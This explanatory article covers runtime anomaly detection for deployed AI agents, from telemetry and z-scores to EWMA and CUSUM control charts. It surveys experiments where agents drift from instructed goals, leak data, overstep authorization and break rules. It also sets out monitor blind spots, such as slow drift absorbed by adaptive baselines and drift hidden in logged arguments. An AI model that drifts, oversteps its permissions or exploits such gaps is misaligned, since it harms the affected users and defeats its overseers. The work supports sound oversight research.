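# Runtime anomaly detection for goal drift and safety violations in deployed AI agents

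## What a runtime monitor watches and what it is meant to catch

Runtime anomaly detection for AI agents means measuring what an agent does while it works, comparing the measurements with records of normal operation, and raising an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal that a user has given it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and information technology regulator, IMDA, states that there is no agreed definition, but most agents share those features. They also have tools, which are functions the model can call to search a database, write a file, make a payment or send a message. A mistake made with these tools can change a customer's record or move money, whereas a chatbot's mistake would only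 be a bad answer.

Developers test agents before release, but mostly in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that an agent may also act differently when given exactly the same task twice. These are the basic reasons to monitor agents after release as well.

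### One task, step by step

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share the summary with the team. The agent searches the company's database, reads customers' emails, saves what it needs to a working file, and sends the result through an external email service. Each action is a sensible part of the job, but the email contains raw customer data as well as the summary, so the company has leaked its customers' details.

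One attempt by an agent at one task is a run (papers also say trajectory, trace or episode). A run consists of steps, and a step is one action, such as a tool call, together with what came back. Telemetry is the set of measurements that software records at each step without access to the inside of the model. For the feedback task it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | Tool | Error | Latency | Text length | Similarity to task |
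|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search database | no | 1.2 s | 300 characters | 0.71 |
| 2 | read emails | no | 2.8 s | 9,400 characters | 0.64 |
| 3 | write file | no | 0.4 s | 3,000 characters | 0.60 |
| 4 | send email | no | 2.1 s | 3,900 characters | 0.62 |

Latency is the time the step took. The last column shows how similar the step's text is to the task's text. A program converts each text to a list of numbers and computes how alike the lists are, with 1 for a perfect match. Someone who knew that these summaries usually run to about 900 characters would notice that the last row is unusual.

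How much of this data a company has depends on its logging. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and two of its documents cover agents. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that the record of a tool call should include the tool's name and, if the call failed, the type of error. The call's arguments and result are optional. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier, and the number of tokens (word fragments) the model read and produced, which can be used to calculate the cost. The agent conventions were still in "Development" status in April 2026, so details may change.

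By default, the record excludes the texts themselves because they are sensitive and often large. This is reasonable for privacy but makes monitoring harder. In the feedback run, the leak is in the body of the email, but a monitor using the default record can detect only that an email was sent and, from the token count, roughly how much the model wrote. Dhodapkar and Pishori report the same limit in their monitor, which detects that an agent called the email tool after accessing sensitive data but not whether the agent first removed the personal details. Some of the runs they count as violations may therefore be harmless.

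Research monitors tend to use more than the default. The basic version in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses 43 numbers for each step. Of these, 32 encode the step's text, four describe how uncertain the model was about its own words, and seven cover the type of action, the latency, the length of the output and any error. A later version adds measurements such as similarity to the task, retries and whether tool calls succeed. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) combines about fifteen measurements, including cost and user feedback. User feedback is probably the weakest of these. A participant in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues summarise warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy.

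*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework from a risk team at the bank Barclays, proposes recording more than tool calls. It would also record messages between agents and "cognitive" events, such as the agent setting a goal or reading from its memory. Whether a company can get these records depends on the software it uses to build agents, since some packages expose all these events and others expose little beyond tool calls.

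With access to the model's weights, a monitor can read its internal state directly, which works better than telemetry, as Dubey says. But many companies rent their models from a provider and don't have the weights. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, likewise recommends building on the observable history first and treating internal data as an optional refinement.

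### Putting the readings on one scale

Seconds, characters and error flags do not add up to anything. The usual remedy is the z-score, which expresses a reading as a distance from its usual value:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new reading, μ is the average of that measurement in normal operation, and σ is its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average. Suppose that the email step normally takes 1.8 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the email is normally 900 characters long with a standard deviation of 300. Then step 4 of the table gives:

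- latency: (2.1 − 1.8) / 0.3 = 1
- text length: (3,900 − 900) / 300 = 10

A latency one standard deviation above the average is an everyday event. A length ten standard deviations above it is not.

Z-scores can be misleading for yes-or-no measurements. If one step in a hundred fails in normal operation, a single failure also gets a z-score of about 10, even though a four-step task will have a failure about once every 25 runs.

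The averages and standard deviations come from reference data, which are records of normal operation. Dubey uses only healthy runs, so nobody has to collect and label examples of failure. Shukla recommends setting up the monitor during a "quiet period" of normal operation, and then recomputes the average and standard deviation over a moving window, by default the last 80 readings. A moving window adjusts to harmless changes in the workload, but a harmful change that is slow enough also shifts the average, so the readings never look far from normal.

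Wang and colleagues keep separate reference data for each goal, because the same agent behaves differently on different jobs. For example, a 3,900-character email would be normal from an agent whose job was to forward full transcripts. None of this is settled practice. Participants in the NIST workshops listed both baselines and the size of deviation that should trigger a review among the field's gaps.

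### Goal drift and safety violations

One of the two main targets of these monitors is goal drift, a departure over time from the goal the agent was instructed to pursue. This definition is close to the one in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025). *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes one way drift could happen, in which an agent mistakes a goal that only serves its objective for the objective itself. For example, the feedback agent has to gather customer records to summarise them. If it spends the rest of the run making the collection more complete, it has drifted.

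A safety violation is an action or sequence of actions that breaks a stated safety rule, such as a rule that customers' personal data must not leave the company. Goal drift and safety violations can each happen without the other. The agent in the example broke the rule while still pursuing the goal the user gave it. If it had started drafting ideas for new products instead, it would have drifted without breaking any rule.

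An agent's run can break a safety rule even when each action passes a check in its immediate context. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this kind of safety violation "safety drift", though it does not require any change of goal. For example, an agent may be allowed to read internal documents and send emails, but if it reads a document that contains passwords and then sends the contents to an outside address, it has leaked them.

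For both targets, it matters when things went wrong. The onset is the step at which the agent's behaviour changed. In the feedback run, one could put it at step 3 if the agent normally saves only the text of the complaints and this time also saved names and addresses. The violation comes at step 4. An alarm at step 3 can prevent the leak, but after step 4 the email has already been sent and an alarm can only report it. Researchers know the onset when they cause the fault themselves in an experiment, but in an ordinary run people have to work it out afterwards and may well disagree.

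Changes also differ in speed. If the database starts returning errors, or the agent keeps repeating the same search, the readings jump within a step or two. Slow drift is harder to catch because each step stays close to the one before it. Dubey explains that a monitor may never raise an alarm if it only checks whether the latest step is surprising given the last few. The drift shows up only in the sum of many small deviations in the same direction. Slow change can also build over weeks of separate runs. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that adopts slightly more aggressive strategies each time, though no single trade looks wrong.

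### Why an anomaly is neither

An anomaly is a reading or set of readings that lies far from the reference data. Anomalies can occur without goal drift or unsafe behavior, and vice versa.

Agents can change their behaviour for good reasons. If the company recalls a product, the feedback might triple overnight, and the agent will rightly read more, write more and cost more. Wang and colleagues note that agents are built to adapt and that most of their adaptations are harmless improvements. They therefore treat a drift signal as a risk factor, which may lead to closer monitoring or a human review, and keep the word "violation" for broken rules. The problem is worse when several agents work together, because they drift naturally as they interact. In *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) call fixed baselines useless in that setting.

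Harmful behavior can also look normal to a monitor. Suppose the agent reports in its summary that 40% of customers complained about delivery, but it made the figure up. It called the same tools in the same order, took the usual time and wrote the usual amount. A wrong number that looks plausible is, in Dubey's words, "undetectable from telemetry by construction", and catching it requires something to check the number against. A monitor can also miss harm that is already in its reference data. If the agent has attached raw customer data to every summary since its first day, the leak is part of normal operation, and the monitor would raise an alarm if the leak stopped.

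Xie describes statistical monitoring as a shift from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" An alarm therefore signals only a change, and someone still has to find out why it happened. Depending on the cause, the company might recalibrate the monitor, send the case to a human reviewer, fall back on a simpler system or suspend a feature. Many organisations seem not to have decided how to respond, and one participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

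### The alternatives: fixed rules and LLM judges

Fixed rules can forbid leaks, and they can cover sequences of actions as well as single ones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a bank transfer puts the agent into a state called "pending approval". If a manager doesn't approve the transfer within 60 seconds, the system registers a violation. Rules like this take little compute, are easy to audit, and make the reason for each alert clear. But someone has to write down in advance what counts as unsafe. For the feedback agent, a rule against any external email after it has read customer records would stop the leak, but also every legitimate summary. A rule against the email tool alone would miss the same data leaving through a web request.

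An LLM judge is a language model that checks the agent's steps for problems. It needs no reference data and can work from a general description of the problem. It could detect the customers' names if given the body of the email. However, each check requires a model call, and judging every step can cost more than running the agent, according to Dubey. A judge given one step at a time also has the difficulty with sequences described above, because each step looks fine on its own.

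| | Fixed rules | LLM judge | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | a specification of what is unsafe | a model call for each check | reference data |
| What an alarm means | the agent broke a rule | a model rated the behaviour as wrong | the behaviour differs from normal |
| Catches the leaked customer data if | a rule covers that route | the judge gets the email's text and recognises the problem | the leak changes a measurement, such as length |

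The three approaches can be combined. Wang and colleagues run sequence rules and drift detection side by side, and Dubey uses a judge only for cases flagged by a monitor that needs less compute. The approaches also overlap a little, since Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor uses rules to grade how risky each step is and recorded runs to estimate what usually follows. The statistical approach is attractive because it can respond to a failure nobody thought to write a rule for, and it takes only a little arithmetic per step.

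The value of such an alarm depends on how soon it comes after onset and how often it goes off during normal work. A lower alarm limit gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Xie describes the standard approach, which is to set the limit so that false alarms stay rare under reference conditions and then make the delay as short as possible. If the company's agents do 1,000 feedback runs a day, at four steps each, a monitor that goes off on 1% of normal steps produces 40 false alarms a day, and somebody has to check them all. A higher limit, or a rule that waits for several odd readings in a row, reduces that number but delays the alarm. The feedback run leaves little room for delay, because if the agent saves the wrong data at step 3, the email goes out at step 4.

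## How goal drift shows up when agents are tested for it

Which monitors can catch goal drift depends on how quickly the agent drifts and whether the drift appears in the telemetry.

### The trading experiment

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts, gave the agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent read the latest prices and bought or sold shares. The researchers had sorted the stocks into those that fitted this goal and those that fitted a competing goal such as profit, so each trade showed which goal the agent was serving.

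In some runs, the pressure to drift came from news articles and stakeholder emails containing arguments for the competing goal but no order to switch to it. In "goal switching" runs, it came from instructions in the system prompt to pursue profit for a while and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to recognize for itself when to switch back.

The main score compares the run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

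drift through actions = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks fitting its instructed goal, over the whole period. If it invested 80% of its budget this way in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the share is higher under pressure than in the baseline, the score is 0.

A separate score measures drift through inaction. After a goal switch, the agent should sell the stocks it bought for profit. If these still make up 30% of its portfolio at the end, compared with 5% in the baseline, the score is 0.25.

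### What made the agents drift

When the system prompt only stated the goal, the emails and articles produced scores of 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. Emails caused the most drift when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless or honest, for example by explaining how higher profits would help pension funds.

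The reminder was not enough to prevent drift in the goal-switching runs. The longer an agent had pursued profit, the more it drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through actions in all 240 of its runs, some of which had 64 such steps. Drift through inaction was usually larger than drift through actions. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks after the switch but kept too many of the wrong ones.

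A longer profit phase might matter because it leaves the instructions too far back in the context, the text the model reads before each reply, including its own earlier steps. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and for the most part the agents drifted much less. Another possibility is that agents copy the patterns in their own past behaviour. To test that, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these examples, and tended to rise most in the models that had drifted most before.

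The paper concludes that pattern-matching is the main mechanism, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and elsewhere the paper calls the evidence "only suggestive". The test also gives the maximum drift score to any agent that does not trade, including one that cannot trade because it is copying random strings. The result is therefore good evidence that agents imitate their own context, but weaker evidence that they pick up a different goal from it.

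### Newer models, and drift they inherit

The models in that experiment date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later models because it is too easy. The experiments in *Inherited Goal Drift* support this advice, since models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift in 30 steps of emails and articles.

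The same models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, then asked the model to continue the run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally went on drifting. The "thinking" versions of Gemini and Claude, which reason before they answer, usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. When the inherited run included a 32-step phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 did. The others spent each new budget correctly but failed to sell the old holdings.

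This fits the idea that agents copy their context, though unclear instructions explain part of the drift. GPT-5 mini had trouble recovering until the system prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

### Drift in coding agents

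In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave agents 12 programming requests in a row and one rule to follow throughout, while comments in the code argued against the rule. In one version, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated login check, and the comments warned that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and did so in every run by the ninth request. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, the agents hardly drifted. Models seem to drift more easily towards values they already hold, such as security, although one of the three models tested, Grok Code Fast 1, gave up a privacy rule under pressure.

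In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in agents that built browser games from scratch. As in ordinary work, nobody was trying to talk the agents out of their instructions. The runs averaged about 1,000 model calls and lasted hours. The researchers split each run into quarters, sampled up to eight operations from each quarter, and asked an LLM reviewer whether each operation still served the task. Across the four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), the reviewer found that 96% to 100% of the operations it could judge still served the task.

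The agents showed no sign of gradually losing the goal. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3 was least reliable in the first quarter of the run, at 84.5%, and stayed at 94% or above after that. Most of its deviations across all tasks broke rules about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan. But the sample covered only about 8% of operations, so it would miss a burst of ten bad operations about 40% of the time.

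Agents also lose rules about how to work more easily than they lose the goal. When an agent's context fills up, the software usually has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three anti-cheating rules, including a ban on internet access, through long programming runs. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary dropped about 6% of the user's requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. This is probably because an agent can work out what it is building from its files, whereas a rule may exist only in the conversation.

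An agent can lose a rule from its context without breaking it. In these experiments, the cheating started before the first compaction, so the summaries cannot have caused it.

Prohibitions can also weaken while they are still in the context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of conversations at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have missed the violations. However, these were harmless formatting rules, and Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke them, so it is unclear whether a ban on sharing passwords would also weaken.

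Agents can also overstep their permissions while still working for the user, which counts here as a safety violation but not as goal drift. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that searches a manager's mailbox for material while drafting a follow-up email. In their tests, the most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting too much data early on. Every task contained a tempting shortcut, so these figures are a poor guide to how often it happens in normal use.

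### Rath's simulated drift curve

A much more gradual picture comes from Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, who proposes an Agent Stability Index for systems of several agents. It combines 12 measurements in four groups, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable:

index = 0.30 × response consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

The last group covers changes in output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in. The monitor calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm if it is below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

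A weighted average like this can hide a large change. If the agents' tool use changed so completely that its group scored 0, while the other groups stayed perfect, the index would be 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. That is not below the limit, so it would not trigger an alarm.

Rath reports that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions in 847 simulated workflows, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114, and that it sped up over time. Rath counts drift from the point where the index falls below 0.85, rather than the alarm limit of 0.75. Because the workflows and the labels for correct and incorrect work are all simulated, these figures describe how Rath's model of drift behaves and cannot be used to predict when a real agent will drift.

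Rath's workflows are simulated, which is easy to forget because the paper's limitations section refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, mention the simulation, yet cite the 73 interactions under the heading "Anchoring to observed data". The real coding runs that Bai and colleagues examined were far longer than 73 steps and showed no such decline, although groups of agents working together for months might behave differently.

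### What a monitor would have to detect

Published curves can make drift look more gradual than it is. Suppose a trading agent invests perfectly for 20 quarters and then puts everything into the wrong stocks for ten. Arike and colleagues' score covers the whole period so far, so it would be about 0.05 (1/21) after the first bad quarter and 0.33 (10/30) after the last, assuming equal budgets and a perfect baseline. A separate score for each quarter would jump from 0 to 1. Averaging over runs can also hide sudden changes. The steady rise that Saebo and colleagues report could be the average of ten sudden changes at different steps.

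One test in *Inherited Goal Drift* points to all-or-nothing behaviour. When the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt partway through, the models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. But the task offered only two goals, and real work allows for more compromise. Nobody has yet shown whether drift is typically all-or-nothing or partial, so a monitor has to allow for both.

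Whether the drift is visible depends on what the monitor records. A search of a manager's mailbox appears as a tool call. Buying the wrong stock uses the same tool as buying the right one, so the difference is in the call's arguments, which the default OpenTelemetry record leaves out. In the privacy experiment by Saebo and colleagues, the only difference between obeying and drifting was whether the code contained "anonymize=True" or "anonymize=False", which would barely affect the length of the text or the time taken. Failing to sell old stocks produces no event, so a monitor would have to check the portfolio itself to catch it.

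A monitor can also report drift when there is none. One that compared each step with the agent's original plan would have done so for GPT-6.1 Sol on large tasks. The agent's adherence to that plan fell from 100% to 91% by the last quarter of the run, but every sampled operation still served the goal. Most of the extra work was an addition to the task that was approved after the agent wrote its plan.

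The onset of drift can be hard to identify, even in principle. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines it as the step from which the run no longer matches any acceptable way of doing the task. This definition requires a set of acceptable runs and knowledge of what the agent did next, so it works better for labelling old runs than for live monitoring. The paper also notes that an agent may return to the task for a while and then drift again.

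Some changes come so early that a monitor may never see the agent's normal behaviour. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) found this with tone in long coding sessions. Models that usually deny having preferences would name a favourite programming language, often by the first measurement, and the effect did not grow steadily after that. Tone is not a goal, but the same problem arises when an agent collects too much data at the start or takes over a run that has already drifted. Rath's index uses the first 20 interactions as its baseline, so it would treat the drift in these cases as normal. A baseline from separate runs that someone has checked would avoid this.

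## Static thresholds, moving averages, cumulative sums and distance measures

Agent monitors take most of their statistical methods from factory quality control. Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924 to detect changes in a production process. A control chart computes a number from each new reading and raises an alarm if that number crosses a limit. Shewhart's original chart uses only the latest reading, while later charts combine it with earlier readings.

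A short series shows why this matters. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, use these 19 simulated readings:

- readings 1 to 10: 1.0, −0.5, 0.0, −0.8, −0.8, −1.2, 1.5, −0.6, 1.0, −0.9
- readings 11 to 19: 1.2, 0.5, 2.6, 0.7, 1.1, 2.0, 1.4, 1.9, 0.8

The readings could be z-scores for the length of an agent's output. The first ten come from normal operation. From reading 11, the onset, the underlying average is about one standard deviation higher.

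### Static thresholds

A static threshold compares each reading with a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations from the normal average:

alarm if |z| > 3

The largest reading in the series is 2.6, so this detector never raises an alarm, even though all nine readings after onset are above zero. It works much better for large jumps. The 3,900-character email in the feedback run had a z-score of 10 and would set off an alarm immediately.

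If the readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 0.27% of them fall outside the limits, or about one in 370. After the average rises by one standard deviation, a reading crosses the upper limit if it is two standard deviations above its new average. This happens 2.3% of the time, so the alarm takes about 44 readings on average. Statisticians call the 370 and the 44 average run lengths, meaning the expected number of readings before an alarm. ("Run" here refers to a stretch of readings on a chart, and has nothing to do with an agent's run.)

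False alarms become more frequent as a monitor checks more measurements. With fifteen independent measurements, roughly the number in Shukla's monitor, about 4% of normal steps would cross at least one limit.

### Moving averages

In 1959 S. W. Roberts proposed a chart that smooths the readings first. It uses an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA:

new average = λ × new reading + (1 − λ) × old average

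The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights of older readings shrink. With λ = 0.25, the newest reading has a weight of 0.25, the one before it 0.19, and the one before that 0.14. Some agent monitors shrink the weights with elapsed seconds instead of steps. The average starts at the target, which is 0 for z-scores. In the example, the average is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 after the first reading and 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.06 after the second.

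Random ups and downs partly cancel, so the average varies less than the readings do. If the readings are independent of each other, its standard deviation settles at

σ × √(λ / (2 − λ))

or 0.378σ for λ = 0.25. Limits three of these standard deviations from the target are therefore at ±1.134 instead of ±3. The average crosses the upper one at reading 16, the sixth after onset.

Smoothing reduces the effect of a single odd reading. If the average starts at 0, only a reading above 4.5 will push it over the limit in one step. To catch both small and large changes, Lucas and Saccucci suggest adding a fixed limit on individual readings, at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations. They also describe a rule for data with frequent harmless outliers, which in agent logs might be slow network calls. The chart ignores a single reading beyond four standard deviations but raises an alarm if two come in a row. They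 advise against using this rule routinely, because an outlier is often itself a sign of a problem.

The best λ depends on the size of the shift. For a chart with one false alarm per 500 readings, it is about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation, and 0.36 for two. At λ = 1 the chart uses only the latest reading, so it is equivalent to a static threshold.

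### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is slightly older. E. S. Page published it in 1954. It adds up deviations in one direction:

C = max(0, previous C + z − k), with an alarm if C > h

A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. In normal operation z averages 0, so the sum loses half a point per reading on average and keeps falling back to 0. After a shift of one standard deviation it gains half a point per reading. A second sum with −z in place of z watches for downward shifts. On the example series, the upward sum and the EWMA develop like this:

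| Reading | z | EWMA (limit 1.134) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.9 | −0.14 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 5.1 |

Both raise the alarm at reading 16. The CUSUM also provides an estimate of when the change began. The sum was last at 0 at reading 10, so the change probably came just after that. This helps someone investigating an agent's alarm decide which step to look at first. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives a formula for the new average, which is k plus the sum divided by the number of readings since it was last 0. Here that is 0.5 + 5.1/6 = 1.35.

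The formula for the CUSUM comes from a comparison of two hypotheses. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who use a CUSUM to detect when a language model has settled on an answer, give the general version. Each reading adds the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the reading is after the change, divided by how likely it is before. For normally distributed z-scores and a shift of size δ, this is

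δ × (z − δ/2)

Dividing by δ leaves z − δ/2, so k should be half the shift one wants to detect. The reset to 0 makes the sum reflect the strongest evidence for a change beginning at any earlier reading. Without it, the sum would become large and negative over a long healthy period, and a fault would have to offset that before the sum could rise above 0.

### How quickly each chart reacts

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average run lengths for a lasting shift that begins with the first reading:

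| Shift (standard deviations) | Static threshold | EWMA, λ = 0.4 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 58 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM and the slower EWMA detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 readings, compared with 44 for the static threshold, and they also have fewer false alarms. The EWMA with λ = 0.4 has the same false-alarm rate as the static threshold and is more than three times as fast at detecting this shift. The static threshold is faster only for jumps of more than about three standard deviations, and then only by a fraction of a reading.

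Ten readings are still more than some agents produce in a run. The feedback run has four steps, so a CUSUM that starts from 0 in each run would rarely detect a one-sigma shift before the run ended. A CUSUM that carried its sum over between runs could detect the shift, but an alarm would then mean that the agent had been behaving differently for several runs, and it would come too late to stop the first leak.

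An agent may also be off course from the start, for example because it took over a run that had already drifted. The sum can start at h/2 instead of 0 to detect this sooner. According to the same chapter, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, and reduces the time between false alarms only from 465 readings to 430.

These figures are all for a change in the average. An agent can also become more erratic while its average stays the same, taking twice as long on some steps and half as long on others. To detect this, the chapter applies the charts to the square root of |z|, rescaled to have an average of 0. With one false alarm per 250 readings, a CUSUM of this quantity takes 19 readings on average to detect a 50% increase in the standard deviation, compared with 103 for a static threshold on the same quantity.

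### In what sense the CUSUM is optimal

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that no detector can do much better than a CUSUM tuned to the right change, if false alarms have to be rare. His measure was the worst-case average delay, meaning the delay for the least convenient onset and the least convenient readings before it. Xu and colleagues state the result as

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

where γ is the average number of readings before a false alarm, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the readings are before and after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normal readings, D = δ²/2, so the delay is about 2 ln(γ)/δ². The formula is only a rough guide for realistic false-alarm rates, but it explains two patterns. A shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect, as in the table, where the CUSUM's delay goes from 10 readings to 38. And fewer false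 alarms cost little extra delay. Doubling γ adds 2 ln(2) ≈ 1.4 readings for a one-sigma shift. The best EWMAs behave in the same way: Lucas and Saccucci give a delay of 11.7 readings for γ = 1,000 and 13.2 for γ = 2,000. With a static threshold, going from 500 to 1,000 readings between false alarms raises the delay from 55 to about 91.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at any false-alarm rate. Its advantage is in the worst case. Lucas and Saccucci found an EWMA that is slightly faster when both charts start from 0, with a delay of 10.1 readings against 10.4 for the CUSUM. But if the EWMA is near its lower limit when an upward shift begins, it first has to climb back, and the delay rises to 13.3 readings. The CUSUM's worst starting point is 0, so its worst-case delay is still 10.4. Bourazas (2026) therefore overstates the result in the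 lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* by writing that the CUSUM has the shortest average run length of all charts with the same false-alarm rate. Lucas and Saccucci conclude that there is little practical difference between the two charts, which seems right.

It matters which change a CUSUM is tuned to detect. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store answers for reuse and count how often each one turns out right or wrong. A common method adds 1 to a count for each failure, subtracts 1 for each success without going below 0, and discards the answer when the count reaches a limit. The paper proves that this method is a CUSUM tuned to a change that nobody deliberately chose. If a healthy stored answer fails 5% of the time, the equal weights are right for detecting a failure rate of 95%.

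If the failure rate rises to 25% instead, the count still falls by half a point per use on average (0.25 − 0.75), so it reaches the limit only after an unusual run of failures. The delay then grows as γ^0.373, where γ is the time between false alarms, rather than as the logarithm of γ. Weights based on the likelihoods fix this by counting a failure as ln(0.25/0.05) = 1.61 and a success as ln(0.75/0.95) = −0.24, or roughly +7 and −1. With the rounded weights, the score falls by an average of 0.6 per use in a healthy memory and rises by 1 in a faulty one. With a false alarm about every 160,000 uses, these weights detect the change after 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast as equal weights. The same calculation works for failed tool calls.

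### When the average is the baseline

The name EWMA covers two methods that detect different things. Roberts's chart compares the moving average with a fixed target. Some agent monitors, such as Shukla's Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), use the same formula to compute a baseline, then test how far the newest reading is from it.

If λ = 0.25 and a measurement without random noise jumps from a steady 0 to d and stays there, the baseline first moves a quarter of the way to d, leaving a gap of 0.75d between the reading and the updated baseline. Each later step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, which falls to 0.56d, then 0.42d, and reaches 0.06d after ten steps. The monitor therefore has a few steps to detect the jump before the new level counts as normal.

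A steady drift is worse. If the measurement rises by c at every step, the gap develops as

new gap = 0.75 × (old gap + c)

It stops growing when the two gaps are equal, at 3c. For any λ, the limit is c(1 − λ)/λ. Some monitors subtract the baseline before updating it, which gives a limit of 4c instead of 3c. In both cases, the gap depends on how fast the agent drifts, not on how far it has drifted.

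Random noise in the readings gives this gap a standard deviation of about 0.8σ, so its three-sigma limit is 2.4σ. Drift alone can push the gap past that limit only if it is faster than 0.8σ per step. At 0.1σ per step, the measurement moves ten standard deviations in 100 steps, yet the average gap never exceeds 0.3σ. The monitor would raise an alarm on about one step in 210, compared with one in 370 when nothing is wrong, a difference too small to notice. In Roberts's chart, which has a fixed target, the same drift pushes the average over the limit by about step 15.

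A monitor could stop updating its baseline whenever a reading looks abnormal. This keeps a sudden jump from being absorbed into the baseline, but it doesn't help with slow drift, in which no single reading looks abnormal.

### Fixed or adaptive baselines

A fixed target has the opposite weakness, because agents often change for good reasons. In a simulation for *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt gave five agents a shared set of 50 questions. Ten had answers that changed over time, such as today's weather. The agents learned new answers by asking each other. Agents that kept their old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance, so the agents had to keep changing to do their job.

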